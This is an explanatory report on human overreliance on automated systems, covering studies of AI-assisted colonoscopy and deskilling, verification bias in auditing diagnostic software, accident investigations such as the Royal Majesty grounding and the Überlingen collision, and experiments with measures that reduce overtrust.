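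Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues argue that the skills of such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in a few months, and suspect the doctors became less motivated and focused without the software. Romańczyk told an interviewer that the team could not tell whether the doctors saw less or did the examination differently, according to Centrum.cz's *Lékaři s AI přehlédli 22 % nádorových lézí*. The number of advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, barely changed, which suggests that any additional growths the doctors missed were mostly less dangerous ones.

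### The Norwegian and Japanese studies

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 colonoscopies performed by 12 physicians and one surgeon in Norway. Each worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a measure that needs no laboratory analysis.

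| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate changed significantly between the first and last phases. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval runs from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two, so a fall as large as the Polish one is unlikely, but a smaller one is quite possible. These doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have come to depend on it. The less experienced doctors had about 17 months' more practice by the last phase, and improvement from that practice could have hidden a loss of skill. The study counted only polyps of at least 5 mm, so it would also have missed any decline limited to smaller ones.

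Pedersen and colleagues think timing may explain why their results differ from the Polish ones. They tested doctors after removing the AI, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Any harm might therefore wear off once doctors stop using AI.

But a Japanese study found no decline even while AI was still in use. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) installed AI in half of one centre's examination rooms and compared 4,712 examinations over three years. In examinations without AI, doctors who had high detection rates before it was introduced continued to improve, and the others showed no significant change. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this "a reassuring signal". However, three years is long enough for practice to make up for a loss, and the study had no group of doctors who never used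 AI.

A published letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), draws a much more worrying conclusion from the Japanese data. Without AI, doctors found larger adenomas significantly more often and invasive cancers more than twice as often. The letter proposes that the software distracts doctors with trivial growths.

Distraction seems unlikely to explain missing half of all invasive cancers, which are usually easier to see than small polyps. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) notes that the study was not randomised. The researchers matched patients on recorded characteristics, but higher-risk patients may still have gone more often to rooms without AI.

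*Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection*, another comparison, covers 17,604 colonoscopies and does not show the same harm. Doctors found advanced adenomas in 5.6% of patients when they used AI and 5.7% when they did not, and the extra adenomas found with AI were mostly tiny. This supports the letter's more modest point that a higher detection rate achieved with AI may not prevent more cancers. However, conference results reported by HMP Global Learning Network show that 0.11% of patients developed bowel cancer 6 to 36 months after a colonoscopy in the AI era, compared with 0.21% before. That is also a before-and-after comparison, so other improvements in care may account for part of the difference.

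The evidence that AI deskills doctors is thin. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence in only one study, the Polish one. Even so, *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) cites an American survey in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses feared losing skills by relying on AI too much.

### Trainees who never acquire the skill

None of these colonoscopy studies could show whether AI causes never-skilling, in which trainees use a system from the start and never learn to work without it. The Polish doctors were veterans, the Japanese study excluded novices, and the least experienced Norwegian doctors had already done at least 100 colonoscopies. A before-and-after comparison could not detect never-skilling anyway, because beginners have no earlier performance to compare with. Researchers need to compare beginners who train with AI to beginners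 who train without it.

Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin ran a randomised trial at the AI company Anthropic in which 52 software developers had to learn an unfamiliar code library. According to Centrum.cz's *Lékaři po používání AI přehlíželi o 20 % více nádorů*, developers who had the AI write their code scored 17 percentage points lower on a test of understanding than those who worked without it. Those who asked the AI for explanations did better. The article adds that people who kept adjusting the AI's output without first understanding the problem also struggled.

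The trial is good evidence that AI can interfere with learning, but weaker evidence about how best to use it. The developers chose how to use the AI, so the more curious ones may have asked more questions and learned more. They also used a coding assistant, which is quite different from software that marks polyps.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes similar results from other experiments. People often do better work with AI, but their later performance without it stays the same or gets worse. These effects depend a lot on how people interact with the AI. According to the paper, the experiments do not prove that AI is eroding learning on a large scale. Companies can easily record what people produce with AI, but those records don't show what people have learned.

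Two programmers may submit identical work even though only one of them could have done it alone. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming practice site that does not enforce limits on AI, and checked which of them had entered two international contests that ban AI and supervise everyone in person. The results are consistent with the idea that the contests' qualifying rounds admit people who use AI to support their practice and exclude those who use it instead of practising.

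Hospitals may need a similar test for trainees. An editorial on the American veterans' study, described by Calafiore, warns that AI could be a crutch that hides a trainee's lack of skill until someone takes the AI away. In the meantime, the trainee's detection rate with AI might look respectable.

### Go players who learned from AI

Professional Go players improved after superhuman programs appeared. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, used KataGo to assess more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021. They compared the player's chance of winning after each actual move with the chance after KataGo's preferred move. The quality of play changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo beat a world champion in 2016 and other superhuman programs followed.

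The data suggest that players did more than memorise the programs' moves. About 60% of human moves differed from KataGo's choice, and these improved too. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although by move 21 nearly every game has reached a sequence that no earlier game in the data contained. Players also got better at responding right after an opponent departed from KataGo's preferred moves, when a memorised sequence would no longer help.

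Players also began to try new moves earlier in the game. Before 2016, new moves were clearly worse on average than familiar ones. Afterwards, the gap shrank by about 85% on the study's measure.

This is another before-and-after study, but a sudden rise after 66 nearly flat years is harder to dismiss as a coincidence than a fall between two three-month periods. A more serious weakness is that the study used KataGo to score the moves. Professionals who had trained with similar programs may have adopted some of the programs' mistakes, and KataGo would have scored those as good moves. Still, KataGo is so much stronger than any human that its scores are probably right in most positions.

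Go professionals study with AI but normally compete without it, so they have to find each move themselves and can compare it with the program's choice afterward. A doctor whose screen marks polyps in real time may see one marked before she has finished looking, so she gets less practice at finding them herself.

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) extracted ideas from the internal workings of AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, and tried to teach them to four top grandmasters. The grandmasters got better at solving positions chosen to illustrate these ideas after studying the program's moves. Some of the improvement could be due to practice or, with only four players, to chance.

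People can also learn from a system without being able to find its mistakes. Professional Go players studied KataGo's moves for years but do not seem to have discovered its weakness with large rings of stones that way.

### What an audit needs

To audit a specialist system, a hospital has to measure how often the system is wrong on the hospital's own patients. People who do the checking must be able to judge cases unaided, and the hospital should test this instead of assuming it from their seniority. In every phase of the Norwegian study, the less experienced doctors found more polyps than the experienced ones. They may have looked more carefully or overestimated the polyps' size.

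The auditors also need to read some cases without seeing the AI's output. A radiologist who sees the software's mark first may agree because of it, so her agreement is poor evidence that the mark is right. The hospital should measure how well its staff perform before it introduces the system. In Poland, AI seemed to raise detection by three percentage points compared with AI-free days in the same months, but detection with AI was three points lower than before anyone used AI.

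An audit needs a reference standard that the system has not influenced. For example, a hospital might grade its software against radiologists' final reports. If the radiologists could see the software's marks when they wrote those reports, they will have copied some of its mistakes, and the audit will count those mistakes as correct answers.

The adenoma detection rate has a different limitation, because it counts only what doctors find. To learn what they missed, researchers can have a second doctor examine the same patients or wait to see who develops cancer. AGA's *Late post-colonoscopy cancers tied to detection rate* describes a Dutch study that linked screening colonoscopies to a national pathology database. The findings suggest that even some cancers diagnosed more than four years after a colonoscopy grew from polyps the doctor had missed. The database is a good independent check, but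 a hospital that depended on it alone might use a faulty system for years before discovering the fault.

### How missed disease disappears from the records

Verification bias arises when the system's output determines who gets the test that would show whether that output was right. Suppose a hospital screens 10,000 women, 60 of whom have cancer, and gives a biopsy only to those the software flags. For simplicity, suppose also that every biopsy gives the right answer and that nobody follows up the women it doesn't flag. The table compares two invented versions of the software.

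| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers flagged | 50 | 40 |
| Healthy women flagged | 994 | 497 |
| Cancers missed | 10 | 20 |
| True sensitivity | 83% | 67% |
| Sensitivity according to the records | 100% | 100% |
| Share of flags confirmed as cancer | 4.8% | 7.4% |

The hospital knows only about the cancers that the software flagged, so both versions appear to have found every one. Version B misses twice as many cancers, yet it looks better in the records because a larger share of its flags are correct. The hospital might notice that Version B found ten fewer cancers, but chance can easily cause a difference of that size.

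Testing a random sample of the unflagged women would remove the bias. If the hospital using version A tested one in five of them and found two cancers, it could estimate that the software had missed about ten in total. But the sample could easily have contained no cancers or four, so the estimated sensitivity could fall anywhere from 71% to 100%. The hospital would also have to test about 1,800 women whom nobody suspects of having cancer. Doctors would not biopsy so many of them, so they would have to use another scan or wait for interval cancers.

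Suppose a radiologist reads the unflagged images herself and finds four of the ten cancers that version A missed. The records now contain 54 cancers, and the software's measured sensitivity is 50 out of 54, or 93%. If she later loses skill or stops looking carefully, and finds only one of the ten, the measured sensitivity rises to 50 out of 51, or 98%. The software looks more accurate only because she has become worse at finding its mistakes. The hospital might then decide that it no longer needs her to read those images.

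### When losing a skill is harmless

Some skills can be lost without much harm. Rosenbluth's *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?* quotes the physician Robert Wachter, who asks whether deskilling matters. He points out that without a stethoscope, many doctors would now struggle to examine a patient's heart and lungs as their eighteenth-century predecessors did. Omer Ahmad, a gastroenterologist who wrote an editorial on the Polish study, replies that AI is different because distribution shift can make it less accurate, so it needs long-term human supervision.

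Ahmad's argument is strongest where human judgement is the only practical way to check the system. Biologists can check AlphaFold's prediction by measuring the protein's structure, so they don't need an expert who can predict as well as it does. Checking what a colonoscopy missed usually takes another colonoscopy, done by someone who can find polyps. Doctors also need that skill if they may have to work without the software, as pilots train to fly without the autopilot.

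Not everyone has to keep the skill, because a health service could maintain a smaller group who regularly read cases unaided, audit the software and train their successors. If Bainbridge was right about how people learn, this group would need a steady supply of real cases or very good simulations, not just an occasional refresher course.

Practising without AI can put patients at risk. The less experienced Norwegian doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in about eight more patients per 100 when they used AI. If a hospital switched the software off so that such doctors could practise, more of their patients would go home with undetected polyps, unless a second doctor checked them.

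## Accident reports from ships, aircraft, power grids and markets

After a serious accident, investigators can often establish what the equipment showed, what other information people had, and why nobody used it. Trials and experiments rarely explain a single failure so fully. Most of the systems in the cases below are much simpler than software that reads scans, and some only passed on information, but people came to rely on them in similar ways.

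### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On 10 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty, sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board, ran aground near Nantucket Island, about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (US National Transportation Safety Board, 1997) traced the error to a loose cable.

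The ship's autopilot followed a programmed route using positions from a GPS receiver. About an hour after departure, the cable to the receiver's antenna came apart. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its speed and heading since the last known point. It chirped for one second and displayed the letters "SOL" and "DR" on a small screen in the chart room, behind the main console. The autopilot did not detect the change and stopped correcting for wind and current. For more than 33 hours the ship drifted sideways at an average of about half a mile an hour, while the map on the radar display showed it on course.

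The autopilot had an alarm for bad positions, which sounded if the GPS position differed from the autopilot's own dead reckoning by more than 200 metres. When the GPS signal had failed on earlier voyages, the position had jumped about and the alarm had usually sounded. This time the receiver and the autopilot were making nearly the same calculation from the same speed and compass data, so their positions were almost identical and the alarm did not sound.

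The officers' manual check had the same flaw. The master, who commanded the ship, had them plot its position on a paper chart every hour, but they took the coordinates from the GPS receiver, so the chart was bound to match the display. All the watch officers testified that they had not noticed the two warnings on the receiver's screen, although they knew what both meant.

A second receiver, which used radio stations on land (Loran-C), could have exposed the error. It showed the correct position when the ship ran aground. Near Bermuda the two receivers normally agreed to within about a mile, so comparing them would have made the drift obvious within a few hours. The chief officer testified that he compared them twice on the last afternoon and found them about a mile apart. By then the ship was probably more than ten miles off course, and the NTSB concluded that nobody had deliberately cross-checked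 the two receivers.

A depth alarm would also have warned the officers, perhaps 40 minutes before the grounding, but someone had left it at the harbour setting of zero. They then missed several more warnings that evening.

| Time | Evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 18:45 | The radar showed an object where the first buoy of the shipping lane was due | The chief officer assumed it was the buoy, though glare kept him from seeing it |
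| From 20:30 | Lookouts reported a yellow light, then several high red lights | The second officer acknowledged the reports but did nothing |
| 21:45 | The second buoy had not appeared | The second officer told the master he had seen it |
| After 22:10 | A lookout reported blue and white water ahead | The second officer acknowledged the report but did nothing |
| 22:20 | The ship suddenly veered | The master ran to the bridge and ordered a turn, but the ship grounded at 22:25 |

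The object on the radar was probably a different buoy, which marked a wreck about 17 miles west of the lane and happened to appear at the expected time. The second officer said he had reported the second buoy because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". The master had asked about the buoys to check the ship's position, but the second officer based his answer on the GPS.

A working GPS receiver was accurate to within 100 metres, better than Loran-C, so the officers were right to prefer it. After the cable failed, the receiver estimated the ship's position only by dead reckoning, which a navigator could do by hand, but the main display looked the same as before. The NTSB suggests that three and a half years of reliable service had made a second source seem unnecessary. If the ship had made 50 voyages a year for three years without a silent failure, however, that record would rule out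 only failure rates above about one voyage in 50, by the rule of three. Comparing the two receivers would have been an easy precaution.

Faults in the equipment's design and installation also contributed. The receiver marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's manufacturer had not programmed it to read that mark. The installer had also left the receiver's external alarm unconnected. The NTSB listed the officers' overreliance first among the probable causes, and also listed poor training, poor design and the second officer's failure to act on the warnings.

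### The 2003 blackout

On 14 August 2003 a power failure that began in Ohio left 50 million people in the United States and Canada without electricity. Operators at the utility FirstEnergy relied on software to alert them when equipment failed. According to the official chronology, as given by BTW Media, the alarms stopped working at about 14:14, and at 15:05:41 the first high-voltage line touched a tree and failed. The failures became uncontrollable about an hour later. By then, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*, FirstEnergy's operators had failed to notice the loss of three such lines and "took no action" that might have contained the damage.

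For the first 51 minutes the lack of alarms did little harm, because the network was still within its operating limits. After that the lack of alarms was badly misleading, but the operators could not see this from their screens. They took the silence as normal, which was an error of omission.

Neighbouring companies telephoned the control room about trouble on the lines, but the operators saw no matching alarms. The regional grid operator in Indiana could have provided a second check, but it also failed to detect the problem.

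The operators depended on the alarm software because they could not see distant power lines for themselves, even though it was no better than they were at judging the state of the network. Telling them to be more sceptical would have helped little unless they also had a way to test whether the alarms still worked, such as a regular test signal.

Trust in the alarms explains only part of the blackout. *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), a report by NERC, the industry's reliability council, rejects explanations such as "the alarm processor failed" and blames the decisions and inaction of people and organisations, such as their failure to keep trees away from the lines. The covering letter to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report* (2004) says the blackout was preventable and calls for mandatory reliability rules.

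The alarm failure still mattered because it kept the operators from using a remedy they had. Investigators said FirstEnergy could have prevented the blackout by disconnecting part of its system around Cleveland, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*. But an operator would be unlikely to cut off customers without knowing how serious the situation was.

### Zillow's house purchases

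Zillow, an American property website, also ran a business that bought and resold houses, relying on a pricing model to decide how much to offer. In October 2021 it stopped making new offers and blamed a labour shortage. About two weeks later it closed the business and announced it would cut a quarter of its workforce (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2021).

In its third-quarter results, Zillow Group (2021) reduced the stated value of its houses by about $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mostly on houses it had not yet bought. According to Fortune (2021), Zillow owned 9,800 houses and had contracts to buy another 8,200, so it had to keep buying after it had lost faith in its forecasts. It expected to lose 5–7% across all these houses.

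A company that buys houses to resell can check a model's price forecast by selling the house, but that may take months. In the meantime, it may buy thousands of other houses based on the same model's forecasts. If the market cools unexpectedly, most of those forecasts will be too high, so the errors won't cancel out.

Even forecasts that are right on average can lead a company to overpay, because the sellers choose which offers to accept. Suppose a company bids for 1,000 houses, each worth $400,000. Half its offers are $20,000 too high and half are $20,000 too low. If 60% of owners accept the high offers and 20% accept the low ones, the company buys 300 houses for too much and 100 for too little. It overpays by an average of $10,000 per house. This resembles the optimizer's curse, except that the sellers do the choosing.

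Zillow's announcement does not show how much this effect contributed to the company's losses. It also does not show that the model was better than experienced local agents, only that the company trusted it. Agents may understand their local markets, as a commentary in Fortune (2021) argues, but they would not necessarily have predicted 2021 prices any better.

Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, said that house prices had proved far harder to forecast than the company expected. By his account, the company as a whole had overtrusted its forecasts, whatever individual buyers believed. But executives explaining a large loss may find it easier to blame an unpredictable market than their own decision to buy so many houses. ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* also quotes the company's other reasons for closing the business, which were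 that it would have needed too much capital and made earnings too volatile. Zillow might therefore have closed it even if it had trusted the model the right amount.

### The Überlingen collision

The fatal mistake at Überlingen, in southern Germany, was to overrule the collision-avoidance system. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner carrying 69 people and a Boeing cargo plane with two pilots were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet. A controller in Zurich was responsible for keeping them apart.

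Both aircraft also had a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which tracks nearby aircraft by querying their transponders. It first warns the crew about traffic, then gives a spoken instruction to climb or descend if the danger persists. When two aircraft have TCAS, the systems coordinate so that one crew gets an instruction to climb and the other to descend. The table follows the timeline in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, the German accident investigators.

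| Time | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 21:34:49 | The controller tells the crew to descend quickly | |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS instructs the crew to climb, just as they start to descend | TCAS instructs the crew to descend, and they obey |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend | |
| 21:35:10 | | TCAS instructs the crew to descend faster |
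| 21:35:19 | | The crew report their descent, but the controller does not hear |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS instructs the crew to climb faster | |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people died. A pilot with no assigned duties on the Tupolev had pointed out twice that the TCAS instruction was to climb. The first time, the captain replied that the controller was guiding them down.

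TCAS was better placed for this task than the controller. He was working alone at two workstations while a colleague rested, and maintenance work had disabled his visual collision warning and his direct telephone lines. Controllers in Karlsruhe had seen the danger and tried eleven times to call him. He gave the first instruction to descend at least a minute too late to keep the aircraft the required distance apart, then turned to another aircraft. He also didn't know that TCAS had told the Boeing to descend, because no link sent that information to the ground, whereas the Tupolev's TCAS had coordinated its instruction with the Boeing's.

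The Tupolev crew's choice was a fatal case of underreliance, but it was easier to understand at the time than it is now. The BFU believes the crew would have followed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first. Their flight manual called air traffic control the most important means of avoiding collisions, though it also prohibited manoeuvring against a TCAS instruction. The manufacturer described TCAS as a backup to air traffic control. International rules left the final decision to the captain but warned against manoeuvring against TCAS. The crew had completed TCAS training, but not in a simulator, because their simulators did not have TCAS.

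Ignoring TCAS was especially dangerous because the other crew followed it. If the Boeing had stayed at 36,000 feet, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it on the path it flew. If both crews had followed TCAS, the aircraft would have moved apart vertically. A pilot needs to know that the other crew will follow the same rule, whereas a radiologist can decide whether to trust her software without knowing what a colleague elsewhere will do.

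Experts knew about the problem before the collision. Law was preparing a review of seven incidents for Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, when it happened (Law 2002, *ACAS Bulletin*). In the first incident, a controller's instruction contradicted TCAS. Law concluded that five of the incidents showed how a poor response to TCAS reduces safety, while the other two showed that an accurate response greatly improves it.

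International rules now give TCAS instructions priority over a controller's, according to Code7700, a website for pilots. The rule is sensible because TCAS does one narrow task, has information the controller lacks and leaves only seconds to respond. But TCAS is not always right. For example, it cannot detect an aircraft whose transponder is not working.

### Air France 447

Automation can also cause trouble by suddenly returning control to people. On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic. The speed readings became inconsistent, so the autopilot disconnected, as designed. The pilots had to fly by hand, at night and at high altitude. One of them pulled the nose up, and the aircraft stalled. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

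The accident fits Bainbridge's argument that people usually take over from automation when the work is unusually hard and they are out of practice. Medical software that refers its difficult cases to a human can create a similar problem, although a radiologist normally has more time to think. The accident is not a straightforward case of overtrust, because the pilots did not accept a wrong answer from the autopilot.

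### What accident reports leave out

Anyone who reads an accident report knows how the story ends, so warnings such as the lights that the Royal Majesty's lookouts reported look clearer than they did at the time. The misidentified buoy had appeared about when and where the chief officer expected one. Fishermen also radioed a cruise ship, without naming it, and gave a position about 17 miles from where the second officer believed he was. The NTSB thought it was reasonable that he had not responded, because the calls were not urgent and gave him little reason to think they concerned his ship.

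Investigators also look for preventable causes, and they usually find several. Finding them helps prevent another accident but does not show how much each one contributed. The BFU found two immediate causes at Überlingen, the controller's late instruction and the crew's decision to descend despite a TCAS advisory to climb. It also blamed contradictory rules and night staffing at the control centre. Readers cannot work out from the report how many collisions would still happen if only one of these problems were fixed.

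Accident reports also leave out the times when relying on a system prevented harm. Law's last two incidents are rare exceptions in which someone recorded the benefit of following the machine. But he chose his seven incidents to illustrate a safety lesson, so they cannot establish how often TCAS is right.

Accident reports also usually lack a comparison group. The NTSB quotes a study of 100 marine accidents in which inadequate knowledge of equipment contributed to 35. To know whether poor knowledge made accidents more likely, the researchers would also have to find out how common it was on voyages that ended safely. In the same study, the most frequent equipment problem was misusing radar or not using it at all, so some of these crews may have relied on their equipment too little.

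The US Food and Drug Administration collects reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices, including AI-enabled ones, from manufacturers, hospitals, clinicians and patients. A report can draw attention to a problem, but it does not prove that the device caused the harm. The database also does not record how many times people used the device safely, so nobody can calculate an error rate from the reports alone.

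Diagnostic software is especially likely to cause harm that nobody reports. If a surgical tool breaks, the people in the operating theatre can see it, but a cancer that software missed may go unnoticed for years. Even then, the software may have worked as designed, and the hospital may not consider the miss a malfunction.

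## Tests of measures that reduce overtrust

Incident reports miss many of a diagnostic system's errors, so a hospital has to guard against overtrust before it has evidence of harm. It can change how staff use the software, which cases the software decides, or how managers check the results. Researchers have tested some of these measures on people, while others are supported by mathematics or by practice in other industries.

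### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

If a radiologist records her own answer before she sees the AI's, the AI cannot influence her first look at the image. Psychologists call such a step a cognitive forcing function, because it interrupts the habit of accepting a suggestion without much thought. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this step and two others on online participants. One made people wait 30 seconds for the AI's suggestion, and the other hid it until they clicked a button.

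The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, chose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and picked a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. The table gives the results for choosing the ingredient.

| | No AI | AI's suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
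| Followed the AI when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |

People in the forcing designs followed fewer wrong suggestions, but when the AI was wrong, they still did much worse than people who had no AI. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment provides no evidence that deciding first works better than waiting.

Overall accuracy hardly changed, so people presumably did slightly worse when the AI was right. The averages imply that their accuracy on those questions was about 67% with forcing and 72% without it. At those rates, forcing improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about a fifth of the time. If the AI were wrong 1% of the time, forcing would lower accuracy by nearly five percentage points. This is a rough estimate, and people may respond differently to a better system. But Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance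 on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, also note that the forcing designs made people rely less on correct suggestions.

When Buçinca and colleagues counted only answers with both the right ingredient and the best replacement, forcing clearly helped only people who enjoy demanding mental work. When the AI was wrong, participants also tended to do better with the designs they liked and trusted less. In another experiment, cited in *AI Watchdog* (2026), three forcing designs did not reduce the AI's influence on 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients.

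Deciding before seeing the AI's answer also doesn't stop people from changing a correct answer. The pathology experts studied by Rosbach and colleagues made their own estimates first and still abandoned a correct one about 7% of the time. Deciding first does record what the expert thought without help, which a hospital needs in order to learn whether the expert or the AI is usually right when they disagree.

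### Explanations that make checking easier

Designers often add explanations, hoping users will spot faulty reasoning. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that this works only if checking the explanation takes much less effort than doing the task. They tested this in five experiments with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone.

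In some versions the AI drew its path on the maze, and when its answer was wrong the path went through a wall. The drawing measurably reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, where following a line is much quicker than searching for a route, but not in small and medium ones. Giving the path in words ("left, up, right") did not help, because people had to trace it themselves. When the line changed colour after crossing a wall, the 15 people who saw it accepted none of the wrong answers. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. Some overtrust may therefore be a choice to skip a check that doesn't seem worth the effort.

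*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) found a similar pattern in 29 published comparisons. In the five where the explanation let people verify the answer, people with AI outperformed both the AI alone and people alone. In 21 of the other 24, they did not, and in the remaining three they did so with or without the explanation. Fok and Weld presumably knew these results when they judged which explanations allowed verification, so their judgments may have exaggerated the pattern.

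An explanation may also let people verify only one kind of answer. A drawn path can prove that a maze has a way out, but a blocked path doesn't prove that it has none. Similarly, a mark on a mammogram shows a radiologist where to look for a tumour, but it can't show her that the rest of the breast is healthy. Explanations are therefore poorly suited to preventing errors of omission.

Many medical AI systems include a heatmap as an explanation, highlighting the parts of an image that most influenced the output. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested heatmaps on 457 hospital clinicians diagnosing the cause of respiratory failure. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows the change in their accuracy, in percentage points, with each kind of AI.

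| | AI without heatmaps | AI with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Deliberately biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Although the heatmaps showed this fault, some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it. Biased models lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by about eleven percentage points. Heatmaps recovered about two of those points, with a confidence interval from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2.

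Heatmaps have helped in other experiments. In one, reported in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays. Their balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 83.8% with an AI that showed heatmaps and 79.1% with one that did not. Both groups detected 90.4% of the disease, so the gain came from fewer false alarms. That fits Fok and Weld's theory, because a radiologist can look at a highlighted spot and see whether it is a lesion. But a review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes a test in which AI raised 35 neurosurgeons' accuracy on brain scans from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding highlights raised it only to 88.5%, a further gain that could be due to chance.

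### Confidence scores, planted cases and work without AI

A system can also display its confidence so that users rely less on its doubtful answers. Buçinca and colleagues tested a comparison design that did this whenever the AI was uncertain, and it did no better than the explanation alone. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites a study in which people followed fewer wrong answers when the AI expressed doubt, though the effect depended on the wording. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy found in 2020 that confidence scores helped people decide when to follow an AI but did not make their final decisions more accurate. They suggested that people also need knowledge the AI lacks. Confidence scores do not help users catch errors the system makes confidently, and a low score may lead them to reject a correct answer.

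Airports use a different method to keep baggage screeners alert. Software adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real bags, then tells the screener that the weapon was a test. This measures how many threats each screener misses, and it counters the low-prevalence effect by making threats less rare. In a 2005 study by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, volunteers searching for objects missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in half the images and 30% when they appeared in 1%. More frequent targets also make people more willing to report a target that isn't there, so planted cases can increase false alarms.

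A hospital could test for errors of omission by planting old mammograms with known cancers that the software had left unmarked, and for errors of commission by planting false marks. A small 2008 experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey supports the general idea. They trained 24 people to run a simulated industrial process. Those who experienced a few automation failures in training later checked the system's advice more thoroughly.

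Planted errors can also make the system seem less accurate than it is. If the system is wrong in 0.5% of cases and the hospital plants wrong outputs in another 2%, staff will encounter errors five times as often as they otherwise would. They may then reject more correct outputs, unless the hospital reveals each test straight away and tells them the real error rate. The hospital also has to make sure that nobody treats a patient on the basis of a planted image.

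Scheduled work without AI can protect attention as well as skill. In a flight simulation by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy in 1996, software monitored the engines while participants did other tasks. Participants who took over the engine task for ten minutes later noticed more of the software's failures than those who never took over. The experiment lasted only a few sessions, so it provides little evidence about whether such practice preserves a skill for years. The Polish colonoscopy centres had AI-free days, but doctors still found fewer adenomas on those days than before the centres introduced AI.

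### Letting the system pass on uncertain cases

Deferral changes which cases people see instead of how they look at them. In a Dutch study, Sarah Verboom and colleagues simulated a breast screening programme in which AI made the recall decision when it was confident, and two radiologists read the remaining mammograms. They used 41,469 past examinations, choosing the confidence threshold using examinations from half the women and testing it on those from the other half.

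With this method, radiologists would have had to read only 61.9% of the examinations. *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* (Allegretto) reports recall rates of 23.6 with the method and 23.9 with ordinary double reading, and a cancer detection rate of 6.6 with both. The article prints these figures as percentages, but they must be rates per 1,000, given the number of cancers.

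The AI was better at telling examinations with cancer from those without when it was confident. It had a 0.96 chance of scoring a random examination with cancer above a random one without, compared with 0.87 when it was not confident. But it would still have confidently cleared a 52-year-old woman whose cancer the radiologists had found. Deferral offers no protection in such a case, because no radiologist would see the images. The radiologists also made more mistakes on the examinations where the AI was not confident, so deferral leaves them with harder cases. The study used past decisions, and a prospective study is planned to test how radiologists perform when they read only these harder cases.

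An AI with low confidence in a case should not always defer to a human, who may be even less reliable on it. CoDoC, a method that Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues published in 2023, accounts for this by learning for which scores the AI tends to be right more often than the clinician. To learn this, it needs past cases with the AI's score, the clinician's decision and the true diagnosis. It sends new cases with other scores to the clinician. On stored British mammograms, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than double reading without missing more cancers, and it cut clinicians' workload by 66%.

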